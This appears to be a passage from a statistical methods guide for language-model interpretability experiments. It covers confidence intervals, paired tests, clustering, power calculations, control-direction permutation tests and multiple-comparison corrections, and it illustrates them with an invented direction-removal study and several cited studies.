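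This formula fails near 0 and 100 percent because it estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy. If a model answers all 100 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, even though 100 correct answers don't prove that the model's true accuracy is 100 percent.

The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy p for which the observed result would be unsurprising, meaning that p̂ lies within z√(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where z = 1.96. Solving for p gives

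[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For task A before removal, this is (0.639 ± 0.097)/1.038, or 52 to 71 percent. After removal it is 45 to 64 percent.

| Correct out of 100 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45.2 to 64.8 | 45.2 to 64.4 |
| 62 | 52.5 to 71.5 | 52.2 to 70.9 |
| 98 | 95.3 to 100.7 | 93.0 to 99.4 |
| 100 | 100 to 100 | 96.3 to 100 |

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible. If all accuracies from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely beforehand, the distribution of the true accuracy after seeing the results is Beta(1 + number correct, 1 + number wrong). For task A before removal, this is Beta(63, 39), and its middle 95 percent also runs from 52 to 71 percent. If the starting assumption is acceptable, we can say that the true accuracy has a 95 percent probability of lying inside this interval.

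### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal formula for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100 percent. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

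At 100 questions, the normal formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed questions, were also too narrow on small benchmarks. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time at every benchmark size tested.

Some of the simulated accuracies were close to 0 or 100 percent, where the normal formula does worst. Its coverage is also slightly low in the middle of the range. If the true accuracy is 62 percent, the normal interval from 100 questions contains it about 93.5 percent of the time and the Wilson interval about 95 percent.

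Miller recommends the normal formula for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands. They object to using it for small benchmarks and small subtasks of large ones. For task A, using Wilson instead of the normal formula moves the ends of the interval by less than a point. Wilson is still the better default because it takes no extra work and also works when scores are near 0 or 100 percent. Jalal-Kamali used it to compare how often six models showed various behaviors, and a behavior that appeared in 0 of 100 responses got an interval of 0 to 4 percent.

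### Why overlap is the wrong test

The two Wilson intervals for task A, 52 to 71 and 45 to 64, overlap considerably, but this doesn't show that removal had no detectable effect. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, even when the two conditions use different questions.

Two accuracies can differ significantly even if their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the accuracies are independent and each has a standard error s. Their intervals stop overlapping when the accuracies differ by 2 × 1.96s, or 3.9s. But the standard error of the difference is √2 s, so a difference of 1.96 × √2 s, or 2.8s, is significant at the 5 percent level. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to interpreting household health surveys, makes the same point and adds that the difference is significant if the intervals don't overlap. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*,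 overlap between 84 percent intervals best matched a test at the 5 percent level.

Both conditions in a removal study use the same questions, which makes checking whether the intervals overlap even less appropriate. A question that is hard before removal is usually hard afterwards, so much of the luck in drawing easy or hard questions affects both accuracies equally and cancels in the difference. With the numbers in task A, the intervals would stop overlapping at a difference of about 19 points. The difference would be significant at 13.6 points in a test that treats the two sets of answers as independent, and at about 8 points in one that pairs them by question.

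### Pairing the answers

To pair the answers, researchers record whether the model got each question right before and after removal. Suppose task A gave these counts:

| | Right after removal | Wrong after removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before removal | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Wrong before removal | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The model lost 12 questions and gained 5. These 17 are the discordant items, the questions that it answered correctly under one condition and wrongly under the other. Give each lost question a difference of −1, each gained question +1 and the other 83 a difference of 0. The mean is −0.07, and the variance is the mean square minus the squared mean:

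variance = 17/100 − 0.07² = 0.165

standard error = √(0.165/100) = 4.1 points

The 95 percent interval for the change is −7 ± 8 points, or about −15 to +1. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7.0 points, and would widen the interval to −7 ± 13.6 points, or about −21 to +7.

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of answers are correlated. Here the correlation is 0.66. If it were zero, pairing would make no difference.

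Wang measured the paired variance for many pairs of models and found it was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's scores. This rule gives a standard error of 4.9 points for task A. The invented figure of 4.1 is lower, which is plausible because both sets of answers come from the same model.

The normal formula for a paired difference can also be unreliable on small benchmarks, where only the Bayesian methods were well calibrated in the paired simulations of Bowyer and colleagues. But when the two true accuracies were equal, the normal intervals contained the true difference about as often as the Bayesian ones, and the Bayesian advantage grew as the accuracies moved apart. The normal interval should therefore be adequate for a drop of a few points on 100 questions.

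### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant items. If removal has no effect on accuracy, each discordant item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The exact version calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With 17 tosses, the probability of 5 or fewer heads is 0.072. Doubling this to allow for an uneven split in either direction gives p = 0.14.

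So a drop of 7 points on 100 questions is not significant, though it might look substantial in a results table. The calculation doesn't include the 83 questions on which nothing changed.

The exact test is more conservative than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false-positive rate, the probability of a significant result when no effect exists, for several versions of the test. They covered 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and correlation, with 10 to 100 pairs per sample. At a nominal level of 5 percent, the exact test's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7 percent. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate came closer to 5 percent without exceeding it in any of the combinations.

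For task A, the probability of exactly 5 heads is 0.047, so the mid-p value is 0.143 − 0.047, or 0.096. Neither the exact p-value nor the mid-p value is significant at the 0.05 level. But if the model had lost 12 questions and gained 4, the exact p-value would have been 0.077 and the mid-p value 0.049, so only the mid-p value would have been significant. Researchers should therefore choose which one to use before they see the results.

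Jalal-Kamali's removal experiment had a much clearer result, despite having only 50 prompts in each half of the data. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped drawing a clarifying question after the learned direction was removed, and 2 started to (exact p = 0.004). The paired interval for the change runs from about −38 to −10 percentage points. This is strong evidence of an effect, but its size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

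### Comparing the learned and control removals

The excess drop needs its own interval, which researchers can again calculate question by question. For question i,

dᵢ = (1 if the model is right after the learned removal, otherwise 0) − (share of control removals after which it is right)

The average of dᵢ is the negative of the excess drop, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √n. Suppose the researchers removed ten random directions, one at a time, and got these results on task A.

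| Share of controls right | Right after learned removal? | dᵢ | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 48 |
| 1 | No | −1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | Yes | +0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | No | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0 | Yes | +1 | 3 |
| 0 | No | 0 | 32 |

The learned removal leaves 55 correct answers and the controls leave 61 on average, so the mean of dᵢ is −0.06. The mean square is (9 + 3 + 8 × 0.25)/100 = 0.14, so the standard error is √((0.14 − 0.06²)/100), or 3.7 points. The excess drop is 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to +13.

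The controls' 1,000 answers come from only 100 questions, so they aren't independent, and a standard error computed from the whole pool is wrong. Miller makes the equivalent point about sampling several answers per question. Using ten control directions gives a better estimate of how controls affect these questions, but it doesn't add to the number of questions. McNemar's test needs each answer to be right or wrong, so it applies to a comparison with a single control but not to averages across the ten.

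Jalal-Kamali compared each removal with no removal but not with each other, though his counts limit what a direct comparison could show. In the first half of the data, the random removal stopped 3 prompts from drawing a clarifying question and made 1 start. If the two removals affected entirely different prompts, their results would differ on 20 prompts, 15 favoring the learned direction and 5 the random one, for an exact p-value of 0.04. If they affected the same prompts as far as possible, the split would be 11 to 1 and the p-value 0.006. In the second half, the random removal changed no classifications, so the split is 18 to 0, the same as against no removal. The learned direction therefore outperforms this control in both halves, although in the least favorable case for the first half the p-value is only just below 0.05.

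### Questions that share a passage

All these calculations assume the questions are independent. Many reading benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Questions written from one template can have the same problem.

Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which treat each passage as one draw from the population. For paired differences, the formula is

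standard error = (1/n) √(Σ over clusters of (Σ over questions in the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄))²)

where d̄ is the average difference. Differences within a cluster add up before squaring, so the standard error grows when questions in a cluster change in the same direction.

Suppose the 100 questions in task A come from 20 passages with five questions each. The model still loses 12 questions and gains 5, but all the changes fall in eight passages. Three passages lose three questions each, three lose one each, one gains three and one gains two. The squared deviations of the passages' net changes from their mean sum to 40.6, so the standard error is √40.6/100, or 6.4 points instead of 4.1. The interval widens to about −19 to +5. If each changed question had come from a different passage, the standard error would have been 3.8 points, slightly below the unclustered figure.

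The adjustment can be large in real data too. Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for the accuracy of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

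Resampling whole clusters follows the same logic and is easier to apply to a complicated comparison:

1. Draw 20 passages at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the questions about each drawn passage, with the model's answers under every condition.
3. Recompute the excess drop.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

Miller gives formulas and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple designs. Neither the formulas nor the bootstrap is reliable with very few clusters. In simulations of a single model's accuracy on clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered normal intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. If five templates produced all 100 questions, the study would have only five clusters, and adding templates would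 help more than changing the formula.

The general rule, according to Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper, is to cluster on the unit of randomization. This also applies when researchers ask each question with its options in several orders. Asking 100 four-option questions in all 24 orders gives 2,400 answers but only 100 clusters, one per question.

### What a null result permits

The interval for the change on task A runs from −15 to +1 points. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with a 15-point loss, a large effect. Writing that removal "did not affect" task A would therefore be wrong.

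To claim that there is no meaningful effect, researchers need to choose a margin in advance, which is the largest change they would consider unimportant. They can make the claim only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the interval for task A would have to lie between −5 and +5. It doesn't, so the study has established neither an effect nor the absence of a meaningful one.

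No statistical rule can set the margin. In the invented study, removal at the chosen layer and rank caused an average excess drop of 5 points in the inner tests on tasks B to E. A margin of 5 points would be generous, because effects almost that large would count as unimportant. Some researchers check whether a 90 percent interval lies inside the margin, which amounts to a one-sided test at the 5 percent level against each end of the margin. Even an interval inside the margin doesn't rule out every larger effect, because values just outside the interval are only slightly less compatible with the data than values just inside it.

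A margin of 5 points is hard to meet with 100 questions. Even if gains and losses balanced exactly, the interval would fit within the margin only if six or fewer questions were discordant, since 1.96 × √(0.06/100) is 4.8 points.

Jalal-Kamali writes that removing a random direction changed nothing. In the first half of the data, the paired interval for the change in the rate of clarifying questions runs from about −12 to +4 percentage points. In the second half, no classification changed, so the normal formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width, as it does for a perfect score. A Wilson interval for the share of prompts whose classification changed runs from 0 to 7 percent. These results rule out an effect as large as the learned direction's, which was the purpose of the control, but an effect of several points remains possible.

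The same caution applies to the test with new option labels. In the invented example, the excess drop on task A was 6 points with letters and 1 point with numbers. If the standard error for the numbered version is also 3.7 points, its interval runs from about −6 to +8, which includes the original 6. The researchers couldn't attribute the difference to the letters from these results. They would need to compute an interval for the difference between the two excess drops, again pairing by question, and would probably need more questions.

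### How many questions a study needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ. For a test at the 5 percent level that succeeds 80 percent of the time, it simplifies to approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q/δ²

where q is the share of discordant items. The success rate is called the power of the test. With 17 percent discordant items, detecting a drop of 5 points takes 7.85 × 0.17/0.05², or about 530 questions.

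| Discordant items | Questions to detect a 10-point drop | 5-point drop | 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 310 | 870 |
| 17% | 130 | 530 | 1,480 |
| 25% | 200 | 780 | 2,180 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions. In a similar example with continuous scores, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

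With 100 questions, 17 percent of them discordant, the smallest drop that a study can detect with 80 percent power is about 11.5 points. A true drop of 5 points would be significant less than a quarter of the time. The observed drop would have to reach about 8 points to be significant, so the studies that did detect the effect would overestimate it. A published drop that barely reaches significance on a small benchmark is therefore probably too large.

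Showing that an effect is small takes even more questions than detecting one. If removal truly has no effect on accuracy but changes 17 percent of the answers, the benchmark needs about 710 questions for an 80 percent chance that the whole interval falls within ±5 points.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer items. Jalal-Kamali calculated that 50 items would give 92 percent power to detect a difference between 30 percent and 0 percent, even at a significance level of 0.001. With 20 items, the power would be 1.7 percent.

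When a model writes out its reasoning and samples its answers, researchers can also gain precision by averaging several answers per question. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models with about 50 percent accuracy, the smallest significant difference is 12 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers reduces it to 2 to 4 points. Averaging can't help in the invented study, where the model gives the same letter every time, so the researchers would have to find more questions.

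## Combining tasks, control directions and layers

The excess drop on task A is 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to +13. The full study has four other tasks, ten control directions per task and six settings of layer and rank. Pooling all the results would give a narrow interval, but an interval reflects only the kinds of variation that the calculation treats as random. Resampling the questions, for example, shows how the result might change with new questions, but not with a new task.

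| What varies | Claim that requires this variation |
|---|---|
| Questions within a task | Removal would lower accuracy on new questions of the same kind |
| Tasks | Removal would lower accuracy on other tasks |
| Control directions | The learned direction matters more than a typical control |
| Fitting samples | The method would find an equally effective direction in new data |
| Random seeds | Depends on whether the seed sets the data split, the sampled answers or the model's initial weights |

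Jiang trained a new model from each seed, so agreement between seeds supports a claim about the training procedure. It would support a much narrower claim if the seeds only reshuffled one dataset.

### What a random trial varies

In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) fitted vectors for 18 multiple-choice tasks and added them to the activations of three models. They ran 15 trials per task, each with a new random 3:1:1 split of the questions into training, validation and test sets. In each trial, they fitted a vector on the training set, chose the layer and strength on the validation set, and measured the change in accuracy on the test set. They applied a one-sided paired t-test to the 15 changes.

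All 15 trials draw on the same questions, and each question appears in about three of the 15 test sets. Running more trials would shrink the standard error toward zero without adding any questions. A significant result therefore shows that the method would help, on average, across further reshuffles of this dataset. The test captures some of the variation from fitting on different samples, but it understates the uncertainty about new questions and doesn't address new tasks.

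If the results of any two trials have correlation ρ, and s is the standard deviation of the J results, then

standard error of the mean = s √(1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The ordinary t-test assumes ρ = 0. If the vector hardly changed between trials, two random test sets that each contain a fifth of the data would give ρ = 0.2. With 15 trials, the square root is then 0.56 instead of 0.26, so the standard error more than doubles. Increasing the number of trials to 1,000 would only lower the square root to 0.50.

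*Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 2003) proposed a corrected variance for random splits that accounts for this correlation, according to *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026). The abstract of an earlier version of the 2003 paper reports simulations in which the new tests had good power and, unlike other tests then available, did not tend to produce too many false positives.

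Many of the gains that Cui and Chen found may be large enough to remain significant after such a correction. All three versions of their method raised accuracy significantly on each of 15 tasks about bias, morality and alignment. But on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the method helped one model and had small or inconsistent effects on the other two. Because the results differed between these kinds of task, a claim about "other tasks" has to specify which kind.

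### How many control directions

Suppose the learned direction were no more damaging than a control. It would then be one more draw, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 directions. If b of the B controls do at least as much damage as the learned direction, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

In the earlier table of results for task A, the model answered at least 57 questions correctly with each control direction removed, compared with 55 with the learned direction removed. So b = 0 and p = 1/11, or about 0.09, the smallest value ten draws can give. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

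Comparing against several families of controls requires more draws from each. In the first screen by Luo and colleagues, with 100 draws from each of three families, the smallest possible p-value after correction was 3/101, or 0.0297. Reaching 0.01 would have taken 299 draws per family.

Dividing b by B instead is a common mistake. With ten draws, this gives p = 0 whenever the learned direction ranks first, which happens by chance one time in eleven, so a test at the 5 percent level has a false-positive rate of 9 percent. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had an effect, and multiplying those p-values by a correction factor would leave them at zero. A scan over thousands of attention heads has the same problem.

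*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that, for shuffled labels, the formula is exact under its assumptions when the shuffles are all distinct and none is equivalent to the original labeling. Phipson and Smyth show that if shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary, which is harmless.

This ranking treats the 100 questions as fixed. If the researchers drew 99 controls and all scored at least 57, p would be 0.01, although the interval from resampling questions would still include zero. Together, these results would mean that the learned direction is unusually damaging on these 100 questions, but its effect on new questions is uncertain.

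The learned direction's score should also be compared with the spread of individual control scores. Treating control draws like extra test questions, and using the standard error of their mean instead, overstates the evidence. Suppose the ten control scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which puts the learned direction's score of 55 four standard deviations below their mean. The standard error of that mean is 0.47, so the same score is about 13 standard errors below it. But this shows only that 55 is not the average control score. With enough draws, almost any direction would pass such a test, including half of the controls. Converting the four standard deviations into a p-value requires assuming a shape for the distribution of control scores, and ten draws are too few to check that assumption.

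### Five tasks or 500 questions

Suppose the excess drops on tasks A to E are 6, 4, 7, 1 and −2 points. Their mean is 3.2.

If each task's result has a standard error of 3.7 points, like task A's, the mean has a standard error of 3.7/√5, or 1.65, and the interval runs from about 0 to 6.4. Pooling the 500 questions gives the same interval, which describes the average effect on new questions from these five tasks.

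Generalizing to other tasks requires treating the five results as a sample of tasks. Their standard deviation is also 3.7, so the standard error is again 1.65. But with only five values, the 95 percent interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 and runs from −1.4 to 7.8.

The two standard errors agree because the results vary between tasks about as much as question sampling alone would produce. The data therefore give no evidence that the true effects differ. But five tasks are too few to rule out a difference, since the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation across tasks runs from 2.2 to 10.6 points.

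If each task had 1,000 questions and gave the same excess drops, the pooled interval would narrow to 2.2–4.2 points, but the interval for other tasks would still run from −1.4 to 7.8 points. The researchers would then have strong evidence of an average effect on these five tasks, but weak evidence about a sixth task.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects between tasks, e the standard error within one task and T the number of tasks. Then

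standard error of the mean = √((τ² + e²)/T)

More questions reduce only e, whereas more tasks reduce the whole expression. The table uses τ = 3 points.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 100 questions each | 2.1 | ±5.9 |
| 5 tasks, 400 questions each | 1.6 | ±4.4 |
| 5 tasks, 1,000 questions each | 1.4 | ±4.0 |
| 20 tasks, 100 questions each | 1.1 | ±2.2 |

Twenty tasks with 100 questions each give an interval half as wide as five tasks with 400 each, for the same 2,000 questions.

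A sign-flip test avoids the assumption that the effects follow a normal distribution. It assumes only that, if removal had no real excess effect, each task's result would be equally likely to have either sign. Five results have 32 possible patterns of signs. The mean is at least 3.2 in three of them: the observed pattern, the one with all five positive, and the one in which only task D's result is negative. The one-sided p-value is 3/32, or 0.09. (The 32 patterns already include the observed one, so there is no need to add one.)

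The smallest possible two-sided p-value with five tasks is 2/32, or 0.06, so even large drops on all five could not be significant at the 5 percent level. With six tasks the minimum is 0.03. The t-test avoids this limit only by assuming a normal distribution. Whichever test is used, five benchmarks that researchers chose for convenience are not a random sample of tasks.

### Folds that share their fitting data

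Both task-level tests also assume that the five results are independent, but in a leave-one-task-out design, any two folds share three of their four fitting tasks. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) points out that such overlap should make errors in different folds positively correlated. For example, if task C's questions produced a misleading difference of means, they would distort four of the five directions, and the excess drops on A, B, D and E might all shrink.

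The formula for repeated trials applies here too. If every pair of folds has a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 3.7 × √(1/5 + 0.25), or 2.5 points instead of 1.65, and the interval widens to between −3.7 and 10.1. The five folds would then provide only as much information as 2.8 independent results.

The researchers can't learn the correlation from the spread between folds. If shared data made all five excess drops 3 points too high, the spread wouldn't change. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) prove that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. In the 2003 version, they warned that naive estimators may grossly underestimate it.

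Leaving out one task at a time can still be a reasonable design. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, among designs that train on the same fraction of the data, none has a smaller leading term in its variance than K-fold cross-validation, which includes leave-one-out as a special case. But that variance is hard to estimate from one run. Their results also assume independent draws from one population, and large-sample results offer little reassurance with only five benchmarks.

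The folds may also differ because the tasks differ. If only tasks B and C produce a strong signal, leaving out either one weakens the learned direction. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) distinguishes this from dependence between folds, because task differences change the direction learned in each fold, while dependence reduces the amount of independent information.

With enough tasks, researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the tasks once, for example by fitting a direction on five and testing it on five others. If the test tasks are independent draws, their results are independent for that fixed direction, and the t interval is appropriate.

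Dependence also affects how researchers combine control draws. To test the average effect over five folds, they might average the effect of each numbered control draw over the folds, then rank the learned directions' average among the control averages. If each fold had its own unrelated random directions, their chance effects would partly cancel in the average. The learned directions' chance effects would cancel less because those directions share data, so the p-value would be too small. For random controls, it is safer to use the same direction in every fold. For shuffled labels, researchers should shuffle each task once per draw and use those labels in every fold that uses the task for fitting.

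### Refitting on other samples

None of these calculations measures how much the learned direction depends on the particular questions used to fit it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the same issue for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model thought to produce a behavior. Using three small models and three simple language tasks, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the data and reran the whole circuit search on each.

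The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.561 across pairs. At that average, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task of predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only 3 (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of inputs, respectively. Similar performance is therefore weak evidence that two searches have found the same mechanism.

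Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Learned directions may be more stable than circuits, because an average of activations changes gradually with the data, while a small change in a score can add or remove a connection in a circuit. But researchers can easily run the same check on a direction by resampling the questions in tasks B to E, refitting the direction, removing it and scoring task A again. If 100 refits gave excess drops from 1 to 9 points, the original figure of 6 would depend heavily on the fitting sample. Cosines between the refitted directions are also useful, but they don't measure how much the effect on the model varies.

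### Searching over layers and ranks

If researchers choose the layer and rank on the inner tasks, they run only one test on each held-out task, so that choice needs no further correction. But they often also want to report the effect at every layer or say which tasks it appears in, both of which involve several tests. With six independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 26 percent.

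The size of the largest effect is also overestimated, by an average of 3.8 points in the earlier example of six settings with independent, normal errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives limits on this bias that don't require a normal distribution. According to the paper, candidates scored on the same held-out data usually have positively correlated scores. For M candidates whose correlations are never negative, the average bias is at most (M − 1)/M times the square root of the sum of the variances. With the example's standard deviation of 3 points, that is 5/6 × √(6 × 9), or 6.1 points. Most searches will have a much smaller bias, but a 6-point effect in the best of six settings could in principle be entirely due to selection.

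Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5 percent, whatever the correlations between the tests. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the first by the number of tests, the second by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match. For Luo and colleagues' three control families, the p-values for the average effect were 1/321, 1/321 and 5/321. Multiplying the first by 3 gives 0.0093. Multiplying the second by 2 gives 0.0062, which is raised to 0.0093. The third is multiplied by 1, so it stays at 0.0156.

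They required the learned direction to beat all three families. No correction is necessary for that joint claim, because if even one comparison has no real effect, the chance of passing all three is at most the chance of passing that one. The correction matters for claims about individual families. It did not change the outcome here, since the largest p-value was above their threshold of 0.01 with or without it.

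In the invented study, the excess drop of 7 points on task C has an uncorrected p-value of 0.06 if its standard error is 3.7. Holm's correction for five tasks raises this to 0.29, so the researchers could not claim an effect on any particular task.

Results at neighboring layers are highly correlated, which makes Holm's correction stricter than it needs to be. A maximum-statistic permutation test takes the correlation into account:

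1. Remove the learned direction at each of the six settings, and divide each excess drop by the standard deviation of the control drops at that setting.
2. Record the largest of the six values.
3. Shuffle the labels, refit the direction at all six settings, and record the largest value in the same way.
4. Repeat step 3 for B shuffles.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of shuffles whose largest value is at least as large as the original.

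If removing any direction at a layer does erratic damage, step 1 keeps that layer from dominating the maximum. With 99 shuffles and six settings, the test requires 594 runs of the held-out task, which is practical when each answer is one letter.

Aamir and Bin Adil used this kind of test in their search for attention heads that predict capitulation. They shuffled the labels 200 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the highest scores.

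| Model | Heads searched | Best head's AUROC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 |

The best head in the smallest Qwen model scored well above the study's usual standard of 0.70 but did not exceed its own threshold. That model had only 17 usable questions, so the best of hundreds of heads can easily score high by chance. The best head also scored higher than the best layer of the residual stream in seven of the eight models. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to having many more heads than layers to choose from.

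Four models failed to exceed the threshold, none by more than 0.005. If no head had predictive value, one model might come this close by chance, but four would be surprising. Their failures are therefore only weak evidence that predictive heads don't exist.

Each head also had to exceed the mean of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations. For the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, this threshold was 0.924, higher than the corrected threshold for all 784 heads together, so the head failed. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy tails in the shuffled scores and recommend dropping the rule. Heavy upper tails would also have raised the maximum, so unusually low scores probably explain much of the spread. Either way, ranking the observed score among the shuffled ones avoids the problem.

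### Checking results before the study ends

Suppose the researchers had looked at their results after task C and stopped there. The three excess drops of 6, 4 and 7 points have a mean of 5.7 and a t interval from 1.9 to 9.5, which excludes zero, so they would have reported a significant effect that disappears once tasks D and E are included. Ordinary intervals have their stated coverage only when researchers fix the sample size in advance.

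Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies confidence sequences to experiments that alter a model's internals. A 95 percent confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and the chance that all of them contain the true value is at least 95 percent. Researchers can therefore check the results whenever they like and stop at any point. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has the half-width

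√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

after n observations. The values of δₙ add up to δ, the total allowed error of 0.05.

After 100 questions, the half-width is 26 points. For a paired difference, which can range from −1 to 1, it is 52 points. The ordinary interval around task A's excess drop has a half-width of about 7 points, so for a benchmark this small it is better to fix the number of questions.

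A second version, which Asiaee calls a betting sequence, is much narrower when scores vary little. Asiaee tested how well restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered the model's ability to choose the right name in a sentence. Showing that recovery was at least 90 percent took 102 prompts with the betting sequence and 1,875 with the simple version. The difference would probably be smaller for an excess drop, because individual questions often change from right to wrong or back.

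In simulations with repeated checking, the simple sequences always contained the true value. The betting sequences did so in 93.0 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the configuration. Asiaee describes this as at or above the nominal level, but if that level was 95 percent, as in the main experiments, the lowest figure is about two standard errors below it, given 500 runs per configuration.

Asiaee also requires researchers to declare the population of inputs and interventions that the interval describes. In one experiment with a pruned image classifier, agreement with the original network was 99 percent when each retained unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. An interval for the first figure doesn't apply to the second. A removal study similarly has to specify its tasks and its distribution of control directions. If the researchers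 stop early because the first few tasks look good, a confidence sequence remains valid only if they drew the order of tasks at random from the population they want to describe.

Adding control draws until the p-value falls below 0.05 is another form of repeated checking. The formula (1 + b)/(B + 1) assumes that the number of draws, B, is fixed, so researchers should choose B before they remove the learned direction from the held-out task.
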